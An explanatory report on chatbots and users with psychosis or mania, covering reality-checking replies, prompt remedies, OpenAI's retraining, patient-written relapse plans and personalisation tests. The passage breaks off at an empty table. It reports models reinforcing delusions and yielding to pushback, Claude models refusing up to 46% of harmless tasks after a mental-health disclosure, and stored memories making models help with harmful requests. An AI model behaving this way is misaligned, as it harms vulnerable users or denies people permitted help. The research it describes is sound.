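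A reply that checks reality might read: "Two nights of listening for people sounds frightening and exhausting. I can't tell what's in your water, but nothing you've described points to your neighbours. Old pipes can cause a metallic taste, and the water company can test your water. Please drink something now, bottled water if that's easier. Have you slept at all today? Could someone come round?"

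This reply acknowledges her fear, which is real whatever is causing the taste. It says that the evidence doesn't support her explanation and offers another explanation that someone outside the conversation can check. Suggesting bottled water makes a small concession to the delusion, but dehydration is the more urgent problem. The reply would also suit someone with corroded pipes and no delusion, so the chatbot can use it without first diagnosing the user.

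Small changes in wording can spoil such a reply. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believed a website's moderators were targeting them. The chatbot called this alarming and asked, "Have you noticed other patterns that suggest they are watching you?" That resembles a therapist's question about evidence, but it asks only for evidence that supports the belief. A research assistant working with Kirgis and colleagues noticed a GPT-5 reply that reinforced the delusion by borrowing the user's vocabulary, in the same sentence that redirected the user.

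Unlimited time makes it harder to check reality without agreeing or attacking. Turkington and Siddle recommend weekly 45-minute sessions, whereas a chatbot can discuss the evidence all night. GPT-5 ended up helping Lee keep a log of the evidence.

### Telling the model how deluded the user sounds

Shimgekar and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They collected the posting histories of 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and matched these users with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small OpenAI model used five posts from each person to imitate their style in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. The researchers also trained a program to give each message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that it was delusion-related.

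When the first group talked to GPT-5, their score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn, while the comparison group's score fell slightly. The researchers then told GPT-5 the score of the user's latest message and asked it to respond "accordingly", without explaining what a good response would be. The first group's score now fell by 0.019 per turn, and the other two models gave similar results. In the example about the moderators, the chatbot now replied that it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works or help the user find support.

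The remedy needs no retraining, but it isn't clear that the number itself helped. The words "delusion score" already indicate what a model should look for, and the study did not compare the score with a fixed warning.

The falling score also doesn't show that anyone's belief would soften. The simulated user was a language model reading the chatbot's replies, and calmer replies may just have led it to write calmer text. A real person might stop mentioning the subject but remain just as convinced. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured language, not belief.

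A scoring program would also flag many people who are well. On Reddit posts set aside for testing, it caught 88% of the delusion-related ones, and 94% of its flags were correct. If half the test posts were delusion-related, it wrongly flagged roughly one ordinary post in 20. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or ten in 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same error rates, the program would catch about nine of those ten and wrongly flag about 5,000 other messages.

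Some of those 5,000 would probably come from people with ordinary religious or unusual beliefs. In the first group's conversations, the DelusionScore rose on astrology, among other themes, and many healthy people read horoscopes. If a chatbot told every person it flagged that they might be ill, it would insult thousands of people for every few it helped. A reply like the one about the pipes would do much less harm when the flag was wrong.

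### Adding guidance to the warning

Aquilina and colleagues compared several kinds of extra instruction on the four openly available models in their study, all of which often went along with delusions. In most versions, the model analysed the conversation and then read its own analysis before replying.

| What the researchers added | Going along with the delusion | Suggesting help, across all conversations |
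|---|---|---|
| An assessment of the user's distress | No improvement | More often |
| An assessment of distress, plus advice on how to reply | No improvement | More often |
| An assessment of whether the user was deluded | No clear change | No clear change |
| An assessment of delusion, plus advice on how to reply | Less often | More often |
| Advice on how to reply, without an assessment | No improvement | No clear change |
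| A summary of the conversation | Apparently more often | Less often |
| A fixed instruction to be careful with vulnerable users | No clear change | More often |

Assessing distress made models less likely to enable harm, except in conversations involving a delusion, where this precaution was most needed. In conversations without a delusion, it cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 times their usual level. A delusion multiplied that ratio by 2.69, to about 1, which means that assessing distress had no benefit.

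The successful version identified the delusion and then had the model write itself advice about how to respond. This suggests that the models could work out a better reply but did so only when something drew their attention to the delusion. The summary probably did badly because it repeated the delusional story just before the model answered.

The comparison is inexact because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so the conversations soon diverged. The remedy also depends on the model recognising delusions. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled as delusional 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed.

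The definitions could cause further false alarms. One category covered users who believed they had been "chosen to fulfil a divine mission", but a priest might describe a vocation that way. The instructions referred to beliefs "disconnected from reality" but did not mention the person's religion or culture. OpenAI's somewhat narrower rule for ChatGPT is that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress.

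### Replacing one bad reply

A developer could also try to catch a bad reply and replace it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 518 of its SIM-VAIL conversations. In each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the first reply that the model judge had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern. The rewrite was meant to validate less and, where appropriate, to slow the user down or set a boundary. The conversation then continued, with the chatbot's own instructions unchanged.

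The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than they would otherwise have been, and this lasted for the five replies the researchers followed. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly predict its later ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user and scored the individual replies, so it may have favoured conversations containing its own writing. A real product would have to detect the bad reply before the user read it.

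### OpenAI's October 2025 retraining

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, after retraining it for sensitive conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's answers. OpenAI said that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65–80%.

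OpenAI defines desired and undesired behaviour in detailed guides it calls taxonomies. For its headline figure, it counted any reply that did not fully comply with them, so a reply could fail by endorsing a delusion or by leaving out something the guides required. OpenAI also used these guides to train the model and track its performance, so the figure partly shows how well the model learned OpenAI's own rules.

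| Type of conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant replies in automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

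The results for psychosis and mania vary widely. In the automated test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 90%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o. The new model gave about 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

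The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a different model might have done better on some of those cases without special training.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of the replies. If each of them marked about half the replies as undesired, their kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, well below the 0.80 that Reese and colleagues' two graders reached. Some of the disagreement may reflect the unresolved argument about confrontation.

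OpenAI's own example of a good reply directly contradicts a delusion. A terrified user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts," and suggests a calming exercise and people who could help. Turkington and Siddle would not contradict a patient so early, although the kind tone may make the contradiction easier to accept. The reply also ends by inviting the user to keep talking to ChatGPT. Sterna and colleagues count it as a failure when a chatbot keeps presenting itself as the helper of someone whose delusion includes the chatbot.

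Outside tests give some support to OpenAI's claim of improvement. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 behaved far better in October than another team had found in August, and the retraining could explain the difference. Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in late August, so their poor results for GPT-5 apply to the model before the update.

### Newer models and the risk of driving users away

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's scores can be compared directly with another company's only if both use the same cases and rules. *DelusionEval* provides a common test, although it covers only some of what OpenAI's guides cover. Unlike the earlier tests that Moore and colleagues review, it uses real users' conversations. On this test, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than Claude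 Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three companies have since released newer models.

Models that rarely endorse delusions can still differ in tone. Aquilina and colleagues' judge scored replies from 0 to 2 for how much they dismissed the user's emotions. In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.71 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.38. Human raters agreed poorly on this measure, so the gap is uncertain. Still, a person who feels dismissed can switch to another chatbot within seconds. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side, and a person with a delusion may well have the same preference. If such users left ChatGPT for a more agreeable product, OpenAI's figures would not show it, because they cover only its own models' replies.

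## Plans written from a patient's own history

Morrin and colleagues propose that users, while they are well, write down what they know about their past episodes and give it to the chatbot. Someone who has been through two manic episodes knows, for example, which ideas came first, how little she slept, and whose phone call helped. Without this history, the chatbot may know nothing about her except what her message says, so its reply to a message about metallic water has to suit anyone who might send it.

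### The proposal, part by part

In the 2025 preprint of "Delusions by design?", Morrin and colleagues name four tools: personalised instruction protocols, reflective check-ins, digital advance statements and escalation safeguards. They want the chatbot to act as an "epistemic ally", meaning a partner in preventing relapse and not only a therapist or a friend.

According to Sapatkin, the instruction protocol would be part of a wider "digital safety plan", modelled on the relapse-prevention plans that mental health teams already use. The patient writes the protocol, ideally with a clinician. It could list the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs in the patient's thinking, behaviour and mood. It gives the chatbot permission to "gently intervene" if these patterns return. The patient might add an "anchoring message" to their later self, which the chatbot would show when they seemed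 to be losing touch with reality.

Permission given in advance changes how a user is likely to react to an intervention. She may well find it intrusive if a chatbot remarks on her sleep unprompted, but if she asked for the remark in January, the chatbot can remind her of that.

Morrin and colleagues suggest embedding the instructions in the AI's "operational logic". The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is the custom instructions box, which is a weak form of embedding because the model may still not follow a plan entered there.

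Reflective check-ins could be a few regular questions, such as how long she slept and whether she has told anyone else about her idea. She and her clinician could choose the questions, but the developer would have to build the schedule. A digital advance statement would set out how the chatbot should behave once she is unwell. Morrin and colleagues describe it as a way to build relapse prevention into the chatbot's behaviour. An escalation rule would cover what happens when a gentle remark isn't enough, which might include alerting someone the user has nominated. They make developers responsible for escalation, as well as for detecting psychotic content and reminding users that the chatbot isn't human.

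### A plan at four in the morning

Take the woman with bipolar disorder who wrote a few lines in her settings box in January. With her community nurse, she could expand them into something like this:

| Part of the plan | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Past themes | "Both times I got ill, it started with a travel company that was going to change everything." |
| Warning signs | "Sleeping under five hours and not feeling tired. Writing all night. Wanting to move money." |
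| Permission | "If you see two of these, tell me, even if I'm in a great mood." |
| Advance statement | "Don't help me with loans, contracts or resignation letters for two days. Don't debate the idea with me." |
| Message to herself | "This is you, in January. If it's a good idea, it'll still be good in two days. Ring your sister." |

A user opens a new chat at four on a Tuesday morning in May. She has come up with the idea of a single ticket for every night train in Europe and has written forty pages since midnight. She wants help with an email to her bank about remortgaging her flat.

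Without the plan, her message looks like an ordinary request from an energetic person, and a chatbot would probably write a good email. With it, the chatbot can match three details in her message to the plan: a travel company, a night spent writing, and money. It has no information about how she slept on Sunday or how fast she is talking. Her message happens to mention midnight, but the chatbot may not have the current time, which is four in the morning, because the model has no clock and depends on the product to include the time in its text.

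A reply that followed the plan might read: "That's a lot of work for one night. In January you asked me to tell you if I saw a travel company, writing all night and moving money at the same time, and I can see all three. You also asked me not to help with loans for two days, so I'll leave the bank email until Thursday. How much have you slept since the weekend? Here's the note you left yourself." The chatbot then repeats her message word for word.

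The reply doesn't call her manic, because the chatbot can't diagnose her and she might just have had a productive night. It doesn't praise or criticise the night trains, or ask which cities they would serve, because any of these could start a conversation that lasts until morning. In remarks to the *Guardian* reproduced in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, Morrin warned that people who are told outright that they are wrong tend to withdraw and become more isolated.

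The plan also makes it easier for the chatbot to reply well, because the chatbot only has to compare a cheerful message with a short list. Without the plan, it would have to infer a mood disorder from that one message.

### What advance statements do in human care

Patients were writing instructions for their own crises long before chatbots. Mouchabac and colleagues (2021) explain in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* that relapse is common and alters a patient's ability to make decisions. The German psychiatrist Julian Schwarz and his colleagues classify advance statements, which they also call psychiatric advance directives, as legal documents. A joint crisis plan is an advance statement that the patient and clinical team agree on, usually with a facilitator present.

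Three randomised trials give a fair picture of the results. *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson et al., 2004) reported a trial in people with psychosis or bipolar disorder in southern England. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis* (Thornicroft et al., 2013) reported a much larger English trial. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness* (Tinland et al., 2022) reported a French trial of directives that patients wrote with help from peer workers, who have had a mental illness themselves.

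| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Compulsory admission or treatment, with a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

The largest trial found no significant effect on compulsory admission. Thornicroft and colleagues had evidence that some sites never fully carried out the intervention, which may explain the result. Staff at those sites combined the planning meeting with routine reviews and did not actively take up patients' preferences. The French result is consistent with this explanation, because peer workers helped patients write their plans. If the explanation is right, a plan helps when someone has worked on it carefully with the patient, and a person who fills in a chatbot's settings box alone might benefit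 much less.

These results apply only partly to chatbots. The trials measured compulsory admission, which a plan can prevent without making the episode milder, for example if staff use it to find a treatment the patient will accept. A chatbot plan is meant to work earlier, by slowing an episode down or getting the person help sooner, and the trials don't show that a written plan can do that. The plans also relied on people to carry them out. A nurse who reads that a patient stops eating when she is becoming ill can visit and look in the fridge, which a chatbot can't do.

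Chatbot software can include the patient's plan in the model's input every time, which is an advantage over a busy hospital, where a paper plan may be in a filing cabinet when staff need it at night. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Digital Advance Choice Documents* (2023) sets out a digital version for clinical use and describes the current situation as "high demand, limited delivery". It also covers what should happen when a choice in the document is not followed. Custom instructions have no comparable procedure, and a model can drift from them without anybody noticing.

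### Care plans that limit access

A clinical team can also plan for the patient to use the chatbot less, or not at all, while acutely ill. Shah and Morrin describe such a plan for the man who became manic after taking magic mushrooms and other drugs. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and the hospital then wrote "no ChatGPT" into a device care plan. Shah and Morrin compare this to shielding a manic patient from harsh noise and light.

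The restriction limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Shah and Morrin judged it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about his chatbot use and the restriction was time-limited and regularly reviewed. When the detention ended and he went home, the restriction stayed in place with his consent. His partner agreed: "we do not want him on ChatGPT". He later wrote that during the episode he had started to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

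Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a gentler plan for the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah. A peer-support worker had won his trust and learned how many hours he spent with the chatbot. The team told him they were worried that Noah's advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk, but they didn't argue about whether Noah was right. He and the team agreed that he would delete his chat history, disable the chatbot's memory, use chatbots only for brief supervised tasks, and rely mainly on a face-to-face group for people with social anxiety. He later said he was disappointed with the chatbot for "misleading" him.

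His plan removed history from the chatbot, and the "Delusions by design?" proposal adds some, but the two are compatible because they concern different kinds of history. A patient could delete months of chats about coded messages and turn off automatic memory, since that material is the most likely to carry a delusion into the next conversation. He could still keep a page of instructions, written with his nurse, that warns about the delusion.

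Both patients also received other treatment, so neither case shows how much the restriction helped. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also recommend structured limits on use, along with restoring sleep, reducing drug use and strengthening human support. They want families involved in safety planning, with guidance on warning signs such as withdrawal from other people.

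Limits are much harder to enforce outside hospital, where a patient can borrow a phone. They also take away something that may have been useful. Morrin and colleagues don't recommend that people with psychosis avoid AI altogether. Sapatkin reports their speculation that a predictable, unthreatening chatbot could draw attention away from the hostile voices some people hear. Stopping need not be permanent, so a patient could write a plan for everyday use whose last instruction is to stop using the chatbot during the worst weeks.

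### Deleting the plan, or arguing with it

During a manic episode, a woman who wrote a plan in January can delete it in her settings, or leave it there and use a different company's chatbot. Mania makes both quite likely, because she feels better than she did when she wrote the plan.

A developer could make the plan harder to remove, perhaps by having deletions take effect after two days. Philosophers and psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Such a delay conflicts with a common principle for mental health software. NCPS's *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools*, from a British counselling body, states that users must be able to opt out of features and decide how their data is stored or deleted. A two-day delay would be a fairly mild breach, provided she had chosen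 it herself while well.

She might instead argue that her psychiatrist has changed her diagnosis, that she slept nine hours, or that she was depressed and timid when she wrote the January note. The chatbot can't check any of this, and post-trained models often abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. The plan could include the line "If I tell you this no longer applies, show me the note anyway." Even then, a determined user can probably get the model to ignore that instruction over forty messages.

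Morrin and colleagues' proposal for advance permission addresses part of this problem. It gives the chatbot grounds for speaking up, but she may still ignore what it says. The plan is more likely to help early in an episode, when she still has some doubt, than at its height.

### Old plans and new delusions

A list of past delusional themes helps most when the same delusion returns. It would have covered Ms. A's renewed belief that she was in contact with her brother, but perhaps not her new belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Warning signs such as lost sleep may stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on what the next delusion is about.

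A plan can also become too sensitive. If the woman recovers and starts a sensible travel company, every invoice will match her first theme. Suppose she is up past 3 a.m. on ten nights during an episode, and on another twenty nights in the year because of deadlines, colds and late flights. If the chatbot reacted to the hour alone, two out of three interventions would be false alarms. Requiring two signs would remove many of these, but it could delay the warning by several days. If she has a nurse, the two of them could review the plan every few months to correct this.

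The plan may also affect conversations unrelated to her illness, since the model reads it before every conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested stored notes and found that irrelevant ones often distort replies. Experiments that give models information about a user's mental health are directly relevant to this risk.

### Being watched

A chatbot that looks for signs of illness could frighten someone who already thinks machines are monitoring him. Eisner and colleagues (2026) asked people for their views on digital systems that monitor for relapse in psychosis. Participants worried about false alarms and missed relapses, and thought human oversight could partly make up for both. Their trust in the system was linked to their relationship with the clinical team. If that holds for chatbots, a patient who trusts his nurse may accept a plan they wrote together but reject an identical plan from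 a company.

*SloMo Co-designing technology to improve psychological therapy* (2024), a paper on a digital therapy for psychosis, warns that people may experience digital therapies as disempowering or even coercive unless the design gives them real choice. Morrin and colleagues call for service users and clinicians to design the protocols together.

The blogger valethrum, who writes as a clinician and an advocate of AI companionship, reports in *We Build Around It* that users often experience even gentle interruptions, such as sudden prompts to rest or eat, as rejection. The user then apologises for talking too much, the chatbot assures her that she is wonderful, and she becomes more attached. The account is partisan and offers no data, but the sequence is believable, and it suggests that patients should choose the wording of interruptions themselves.

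A patient may misread the anchoring message. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) argues that some psychiatric patients may interpret chatbot replies in ways that typical users would not, and that technical fixes do not remove the problem. The woman with bipolar disorder may recognise her note from January, but a man who believes that an impostor controls his account may take a message signed with his own name as proof of the impostor. For him, and for others whose delusions are about the chatbot itself, limiting access to the chatbot looks safer than having it deliver a plan.

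### Consent that comes and goes

A patient who could weigh up a plan and agree to it in January may be unable to do so in May, or she may still be able to and have changed her mind. Her messages to the chatbot would look much the same in either case.

Services staffed by people handle this by assessing capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Shah and Morrin's patient lacked capacity when the hospital restricted his chatbot use, and his later consent gave the restriction a different basis. Weeks later, doctors at a private hospital judged that he had the capacity to refuse olanzapine, and they stopped prescribing it. A chatbot can't make such assessments reliably. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, the researcher Edgcomb says the tension becomes acute when an AI predicts a relapse and triggers interventions the patient rejects.

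How much uncertainty about a patient's capacity is acceptable depends on what the plan allows the chatbot to do. If it wrongly holds back an email to the bank for two days, a healthy woman is annoyed and writes it herself. If it wrongly alerts her employer or the police, she could lose her job or end up in a cell. A lot of uncertainty is therefore acceptable when the chatbot can only withhold help, ask a question or show her own words back to her, but she and her clinician would need to agree much more precise rules for contacting other people.

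### Health details in a company's hands

This plan would put a highly sensitive list of someone's delusions, warning signs and family contacts on a technology company's servers. Many users misunderstand how such information is protected there. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the health-privacy law that covers licensed therapists, also covered what they told the chatbot. They also tended to think emotional disclosures needed less protection than financial details.

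Morrin himself has suggested limiting the kinds of personal information that users can share with chatbots, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis co-creating delusions with technology*. This is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends on sharing such information. One compromise is to write the plan without a diagnosis. For example, a user could write "If I want to move money after a night without sleep, ask me to wait two days," which a cautious person with no illness might also write.

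Even if she leaves out the plan or the diagnosis, talking to the chatbot about how she feels would still expose her condition. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played 240 users with profiles drawn from an American health survey and was told to treat personal information as private. Another model then tried to work out each profile from the conversation alone. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers classed as most sensitive. Exposure was not concentrated in the longest chats or among the most distressed users.

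These were artificial conversations about emotional difficulties, so the rates would probably be lower for someone who mostly asks practical questions. A written plan is also riskier than scattered clues, since anyone who obtained it could read the patient's history in a minute. But for people who already confide in a chatbot, the plan gives the company less new information than it may seem to.

### Trials with patients

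No published trial appears to have tested any of these plans with patients. Morrin and colleagues called for urgent trials in their preprint, and their July 2026 abstract still lists the tools as proposals. The cases of the 19-year-old and the man on magic mushrooms show that teams can agree limits on chatbot use with patients, but neither team gave the chatbot a plan to follow.

Some people apparently write such plans without clinicians. According to a post by valethrum, members of AI-companion communities write "living safety protocols" with their chatbots and revise them when they move to a new model. The protocols include safe words, grounding practices and permission for the chatbot to refuse. The post gives no figures on whether they prevent crises, and a person with delusions who drafts one with a sycophantic chatbot may get a protocol that accommodates those delusions.

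Hospitals could first try these plans with patients they already follow. AMIA's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) proposes using a chatbot to monitor people who have just left hospital after psychosis, because some stop treatment too early and relapse. These patients have recently experienced their own warning signs and have a team that could help them write a plan.

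## Tests of telling the chatbot about its user

Researchers have tested simpler versions of a patient-written plan, giving a chatbot a few facts about the user or notes from earlier chats. The extra information made replies safer in some tests but led to needless refusals or dangerous help in others. None of these tests measured replies to a user with psychosis or mania.

### The same reply for different people

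Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined in *Safe for Whom?* how much the safety of a reply depends on who receives it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. The health questions covered diet, everyday stress, risky habits such as heavy drinking, and caring for relatives. A typical one was "What's the best way to deal with feeling isolated and anxious?"

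People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile gave 14 details, such as age, debts, health and social contacts. The highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, for example a chronic illness, little money and nobody to turn to.

The chatbots received only the questions. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. Without a profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". When the profile described a highly vulnerable user, the same replies averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose slightly.

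Part of this drop may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for users with many constraints and add one for users with strong resources. But the drop was two points, so a one-point adjustment can't easily explain all of it. Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar gap in real conversations. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the health conversations on the same scale. In 5,657 of these conversations, the person had revealed something lasting in an earlier chat, such as an illness, a medication or a money problem. Gemini scored those conversations again with that information.

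About one in four of the conversations that the judge had first rated low-risk now counted as high-risk. Fasting, for example, is harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Risk rose most for fitness advice, followed by conversations about emotional wellbeing. In India, the share of emotional wellbeing conversations rated high-risk rose from 40.7% to 61.7%. The scoring rule came from Kempermann and colleagues, so it may share their judge's bias. But in every country at least 12.5% of the conversations lost three points or more, and a one-point allowance can't explain a drop that large.

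The share of these conversations rated high-risk, when scored without the user's history, rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. In the tests on delusions, by contrast, newer models generally did better. One possible reason is that each conversation took the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that in most of the high-risk cases they read, the user's history already contained the information ChatGPT needed. ChatGPT used it to adjust the tone and content of its advice but did not become more careful. This criticism is only partly justified, because the conversations go back to December 2022, and ChatGPT could not draw on all of a user's past chats until April 2025. If someone had mentioned an ulcer in a different chat, the model may never have received that information. The study shows that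 many replies were wrong for the person who got them, but not that a better-informed model would have given better ones.

### When the user mentions a vulnerability

A second experiment by Kempermann and colleagues tested this more directly by adding one, three or five facts about the user to the question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without information about the user. That gap is no larger than the one point the judge could deduct for vulnerability, so the scores may understate how much the replies improved.

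The researchers also compared two ways of choosing the facts. Professionals ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, but the two lists were nearly the same. On the health topics, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts appeared on both. People may therefore be willing to volunteer most of what a professional would want to know. However, these users were only saying what they would do, and people who don't think they are ill can't tell a chatbot about their illness.

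The test closest to psychiatry concerns eating disorders. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders, with and without a short bio of the user. The bios resembled social media profiles and mentioned hobbies and two of three characteristics (race, gender and body mass index, or BMI). About 70% also mentioned an eating disorder, for example by saying that the user was relapsing.

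A model judge scored the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide it. On a scale where 100% means low risk in every category, bios that mentioned an eating disorder raised the average score by 10–14 points. The average gain across all bios was only 6–8 points, so those that didn't mention the illness can have added little. The improvement is more convincing because the judge also read the bios and expected more care towards users who had disclosed a problem. The models refused outright 0.04% of the time, so the gain came from better advice rather than from refusals.

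But the bios also reduced protection for some users. Replies to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than replies to those with a high BMI for two of the models, and 25 points higher for the third. Smaller gaps favoured women over men and white users over Black and Asian users. Some extra caution is reasonable when a user's weight is very low, because that is medically dangerous. But a heavier person who asks how to stop eating for a week also needs a careful answer, and her BMI seems to have made the models less likely to give one. Mentioning an eating disorder also made the models slightly worse at challenging narrow ideas about who gets one.

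A clinician independently rated replies to 30 of the questions and chose the same risk level as the judge 74% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. The clinician checked only replies to questions without bios, so the comparison between different users depends more on the judge.

### Disclosure and refusals

A chatbot that knows about a user's mental illness may also become less willing to help with ordinary things. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which use tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks. The agents received malicious tasks and harmless counterparts. Some requests came with no user bio, some with a few lines about a job, films and travel, and some with the same lines plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

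| Model | What was measured | No bio | Ordinary bio | Bio with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Average completion of harmful tasks | 38.9% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average completion of harmful tasks | 51.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average completion of harmful tasks | 13.7% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless tasks refused | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
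| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless tasks refused | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harmless tasks refused | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

The disclosure modestly reduced help with harmful tasks, but a good part of the reduction came from the ordinary bio. For DeepSeek, the bio's lines about films and travel accounted for 6.8 points of the 9.7-point reduction. The disclosure's additional effect was not always statistically significant, and the protection was fragile.

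Claude Opus 4.5 refused 46% of the harmless tasks after the disclosure, compared with 38.1% when it had only the ordinary bio. These tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so it would probably refuse fewer everyday requests, such as booking a train. Even so, a user who finds her chatbot less useful after telling it about her illness has a good reason to delete that information, including any instructions she has written for a crisis.

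In a smaller test of three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently have the same effect, so something about mental illness in particular may have made the models more cautious. Yildirim suggests that the models may treat mental illness as a sign of vulnerability, or that certain words may trigger a safety filter. Stigma is another possible explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it or rule it out.

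### Stigma in the models' reasoning

There is some evidence that models associate mental illness with danger and incompetence. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models descriptions of invented people with various conditions. They asked, for example, how willing the model would be to have the person as a neighbour, and how likely the person was to be violent. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. With the help of clinicians, the researchers defined several kinds of stigma and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for them in the reasoning.

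The models' reasoning was considerably more stigmatising than their final answers. One model said it would probably accept a depressed woman into the family, partly because depression is treatable, which implies that the family could reasonably reject someone with an untreatable illness. The models most often assumed danger when the description was of schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. One wrote that the state of a man with symptoms of schizophrenia "requires treatment, not socializing". Telling the models to act as therapists tended to improve their final answers but made their reasoning more stigmatising.

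Some of the labels are debatable. The researchers cite the remark that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder" as an example of treating normal behaviour as illness, but they wrote the description of him to portray an eating disorder. Wang and colleagues criticise models for missing such signs. A chatbot has to notice them to protect a user, and the remark becomes harmful mainly if the chatbot then lectures him, excludes him or ignores what he asked.

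The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company with a commercial interest in how chatbots compare with therapists. Their questions were about people other than the user, so the results don't show how a model treats a user who says he has schizophrenia. The results do suggest a risk in giving a model only a diagnosis, because the model has to fill in what the diagnosis means. An instruction such as "if I haven't slept, ask me to wait two days" leaves less room for a stereotype.

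### Harmless details that excuse a dangerous request

Personal information can also make a chatbot too willing to help. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "intent legitimation". In one example, notes about a user's hiking trips led a chatbot to treat a dangerous request as an innocent question about campfires. The notes were true, and nobody had planted them to mislead the model.

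The researchers invented users with long, harmless chat histories about work, hobbies and plans. They asked five models harmful questions, either with no memories or with three memories chosen by one of five memory systems. They used an automatic judge to count the replies that both went along with the question and gave practical help.

| Model | Harmful replies, no memory | Harmful replies, with memory | Self-harm questions, no memory | Self-harm questions, with memory |
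|---|---|---|---|---|
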